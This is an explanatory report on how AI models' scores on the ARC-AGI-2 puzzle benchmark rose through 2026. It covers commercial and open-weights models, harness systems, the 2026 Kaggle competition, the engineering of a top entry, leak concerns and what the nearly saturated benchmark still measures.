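These results suggest that the benchmarks measure partly different abilities. Both require inferring rules, but only the games also require choosing informative experiments, discovering the goal and keeping track of a long history. Heavy practice on grid puzzles could also produce this mismatch by raising ARC-AGI-2 scores without making a model better at exploring. The total scores don't show how much each factor contributes.

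The abilities are still related. On ARC Prize's list for June to November 2026, no model with less than 83% on ARC-AGI-2 scored above about 10% on ARC-AGI-3. Among models with scores on both tests, every one above 91% on ARC-AGI-2 except GPT-5.6 scored at least 96% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at the puzzles may be necessary but not sufficient for the games, or the strongest new models may simply be better at both.

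High scores on ARC-AGI-3 may not carry over to other games either. Prime Agent, a system running on Opus 5, scored 95.5% on the public games, but it did no better than Opus 5 in the basic harness on the 20 hardest games in DiG-bench. Even when only the best model's score is counted for each of those games, models in the basic harness scored the equivalent of only nine wins out of 20.

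## How soon did other systems pass 77.1%?

OpenAI passed Gemini 3.1 Pro's score within six weeks. In March 2026, its GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. GPT-5.5 followed with 85.0%, a score that the AI tools directory There's An AI For That dates to 23 April. Google's Deep Think mode had scored slightly less, 84.6%, in February.

The table shows how the highest score of a standard model changed from February to November. The scores from June on come from ARC Prize's results list.

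| Date in 2026 | Model | Company | ARC-AGI-2 | Credit missed, in tasks out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 77.1% | 27.5 |
| March | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 83.3% | 20 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 85.0% | 18 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 89.2% | 13 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 92.5% | 9 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | OpenAI | 95.0% | 6 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 95.8% | 5 |

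Google and Anthropic were close behind in November, with 94.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The date for Fable 5 is its release date, and its verified score came later. ARC Prize at first declined to run the hidden tasks because Anthropic insisted on keeping the data users sent to the model. DeepLearning.AI reports in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that ARC Prize promised to publish a score if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

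Newer models did not always score higher. AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the standard GPT-5.4 at 73.3% in March and Claude Opus 4.7 at 75.8% in April. Both scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro, though by margins small enough to be due to chance. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 67.1% in August, and Grok 4.7 scored 61.4% in September. Of the 38 releases on ARC Prize's list from June to November, 17 scored above 77.1%, all of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek or Thinking Machines.

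### Smaller and open-weights models

A smaller Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, passed Gemini 3.1 Pro in August with a score of 84.6%. Its predecessor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had scored 60.4% 23 days earlier, on 21 July. Small models from other companies scored lower than Gemini 3.7 Flash: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 59.6% in July, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% in October.

Open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, took about eight months to reach 77.1%. In February, Imbue scored 34.0% on the public tasks with Kimi K2.5, which it believed was the best result from any open-weights model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% on the semi-private tasks in September. On 17 October, DeepSeek (2026) released an update, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, which scored 78.1%. It leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by about one task, so the two models are effectively tied.

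DeepSeek offers the October weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. It released the September weights on the same terms.

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored higher still, at 81.7% in November, but it is less clear whether its weights are available. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes two related models, Inkling and Inkling 2 Mini, as open-weights, but they scored only 36.5% and 49.3%.

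### Systems built on Gemini 3.1 Pro

Outside developers reported scores well above 77.1% by running Gemini 3.1 Pro itself in a harness. They used the public tasks, on which the model scored 88.1% without a harness.

| System | Score | Task set | Verified by ARC Prize? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 77.1% | semi-private | yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode | 84.6% | semi-private | yes |
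| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 88.1% | public | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with PoTRE, one answer per task | 78.3% | public | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Noemon's system | 92.5% | public | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Imbue's loop | 95.1% | public | no |

Imbue submitted its system for testing on the semi-private tasks, but ARC Prize had paused new community submissions. Two rough calculations suggest what the system might have scored. Gemini alone scored 11 points lower on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones, and the same drop would take Imbue's 95.1% to about 84%. On the public tasks, Imbue's system recovered 59% of the credit that Gemini missed. If it did the same on the semi-private tasks, it would score about 91%.

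Confluence Labs, a startup whose system uses language models to write programs, reported 97.9% on the public tasks that same week, higher than Imbue's score, at $11.77 per task. That is also higher than any verified score on the semi-private tasks to date, but scores on the two sets are not comparable.

### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize holds its yearly offline competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. It ranks entries during the contest by their scores on the semi-private tasks and chooses the winners by their scores on the private tasks. Winners must publish their code to collect their prizes.

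ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), on the news site Paktechstan, reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as "Fields Model", won with 91.25% on the private tasks. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score. Four teams passed ARC Prize's target of 85%. The 2025 winner, NVARC, had scored 24.03%, so the winning score rose in one year from the equivalent of about 29 tasks to 109.5.

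Entries to the 2026 contest could run for only twelve hours on four L4 chips, a modest type of Nvidia processor. A submission covers both hidden sets, or 240 tasks, so it has an average of three minutes per task. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts the computing budget at about $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, less than half of what Gemini 3.1 Pro cost per task.

In 2025, these limits ruled out the methods that had raised commercial models' scores. NVIDIA, whose researchers made up the NVARC team, explains that long reasoning and agents took too much time. The team did the slow reasoning in advance, while generating its practice puzzles. By 2026, competitors could run a much larger model and a group of agents in the same kind of contest.

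### How one top system works

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% in the running standings. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and solves a task in three stages:

1. Several agents, each a separate session of the model, start on the task independently.
2. Each agent writes a program that turns input grids into output grids, and tests it.
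3. Another component, the refiner, inspects the agents' solutions and revises the proposed output grids.

Separate agents are useful when the examples fit more than one rule. In the invented corner-cell puzzle, the examples don't show what happens when two moving cells are in the same row. Two agents could write different programs that both reproduce all the examples, and a refiner given both could submit one answer from each.

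Much of the work went into fitting the model into memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, 176 billion parameters take up 352 gigabytes, while four L4 chips have a total of 96 gigabytes. Frieder removed some of the model's experts, the parts of the network that each handle only some tokens, and stored the rest at three bits per parameter. Even with all the experts kept, three bits per parameter would reduce the total to 66 gigabytes. Frieder then trained the compressed model to imitate the original, to limit the loss of accuracy. To save time, a small "drafter" model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them instead of generating each one itself.

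Frieder attributes the result to many such choices together, with no single one responsible for most of it.

These competition scores do not show that an open model reasons better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Frieder's agents could run code and test their programs, while Gemini had no tools. Gemini with Imbue's loop is a closer match to Frieder's agents, but it has no hidden-task score.

### Do the private results ease the worry about leaks?

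By late 2026, ARC Prize had been sending the semi-private tasks to AI companies for more than a year and a half. A leak of those tasks would narrow the gap between public and semi-private scores, which was 11 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5, released in July, solved 114 of the 120 public tasks (95.0%) at max effort, according to ARC Prize's task-by-task results, and scored 90.4% on the semi-private set, a gap of less than 5 points. A better model could also narrow the gap without any leak.

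ARC Prize has never sent the private tasks to a model provider, and an offline entry can't send them anywhere. Chen's 91.25% therefore shows that an AI system can solve about nine in ten of these puzzles without a leak, and on inexpensive hardware. Before the 2026 competition, the best private score was 24%, and a sceptic could reasonably have asked whether the much higher semi-private scores were genuine, but a leak is no longer needed to explain scores around 90%.

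This is indirect evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Chen's system came out more than nine months later and works differently, and Gemini has never been tested on the private tasks. Leaked tasks could still have added a few points to Gemini's score or to any other commercial model's.

A better check would compare one system's scores on both hidden sets, which the competition reports for every entry. If the developers of an open model had trained it on leaked semi-private tasks, an entry built on that model should do better on those tasks than on the private ones. A small gap could still have an innocent cause, because competitors see their semi-private scores during the contest and can adjust their systems to raise them.

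Like the semi-private set, the private set offers no protection against heavy practice on similar puzzles.

### What can a nearly exhausted benchmark still measure?

ARC-AGI-2 can no longer rank the best models, because even a perfect score would not be a statistically significant improvement on GPT-6.2's. GPT-6.2 missed the equivalent of five of the 120 tasks. Ignoring partial credit, a model that solved all 120 would differ from it only on those five. If the two models were equally good, there would be a 1-in-16 chance that all five differences favoured the same model, which is above the conventional threshold of 1 in 20.

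By the same test, a lead must be at least six tasks, or 5 points, to be significant. Eight other models on ARC Prize's list, including Gemini 4 Carbon, Fable 5.2 and GPT-5.6, are within 5 points of GPT-6.2.

ARC Prize's results for Opus 5 show how much can change between two runs of one model. On the public tasks, Opus solved eight at max effort that it missed at high effort, but missed three that it solved at high effort. The results differed on 11 tasks, about twice the number that separates the highest- and lowest-scoring of those nine models.

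The benchmark still distinguishes between weaker models. In October and November 2026, ARC Prize listed new releases at 1.9%, 23.5%, 49.3%, 61.8% and 78.1%. Small models and models from newer companies will probably have scores across this range for some time.

Some ARC-AGI-2 scores require little computation. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) tested AlexNot, a system with no neural network that searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks, using 30 seconds of CPU time and $0.000035 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far higher but cost about 27,000 times as much. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's system, and the combination scored 31.53% on Kaggle's live leaderboard.

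The competing models also differ greatly in size. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% in the same standings. Frieder's model has more than 2,000 times as many parameters.

Chollet's definition of intelligence suggests another way to use the benchmark, with a limit on how much data a system may learn from before the test. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde argues that the benchmark is still unsaturated for data efficiency if one excludes large language models and systems trained on many synthetic puzzles. Vakde trained a small network from scratch on only the puzzles, in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, so 77.1% would still be an extraordinary score under those conditions.

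ARC Prize is ending the ARC-AGI-2 competition anyway. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.
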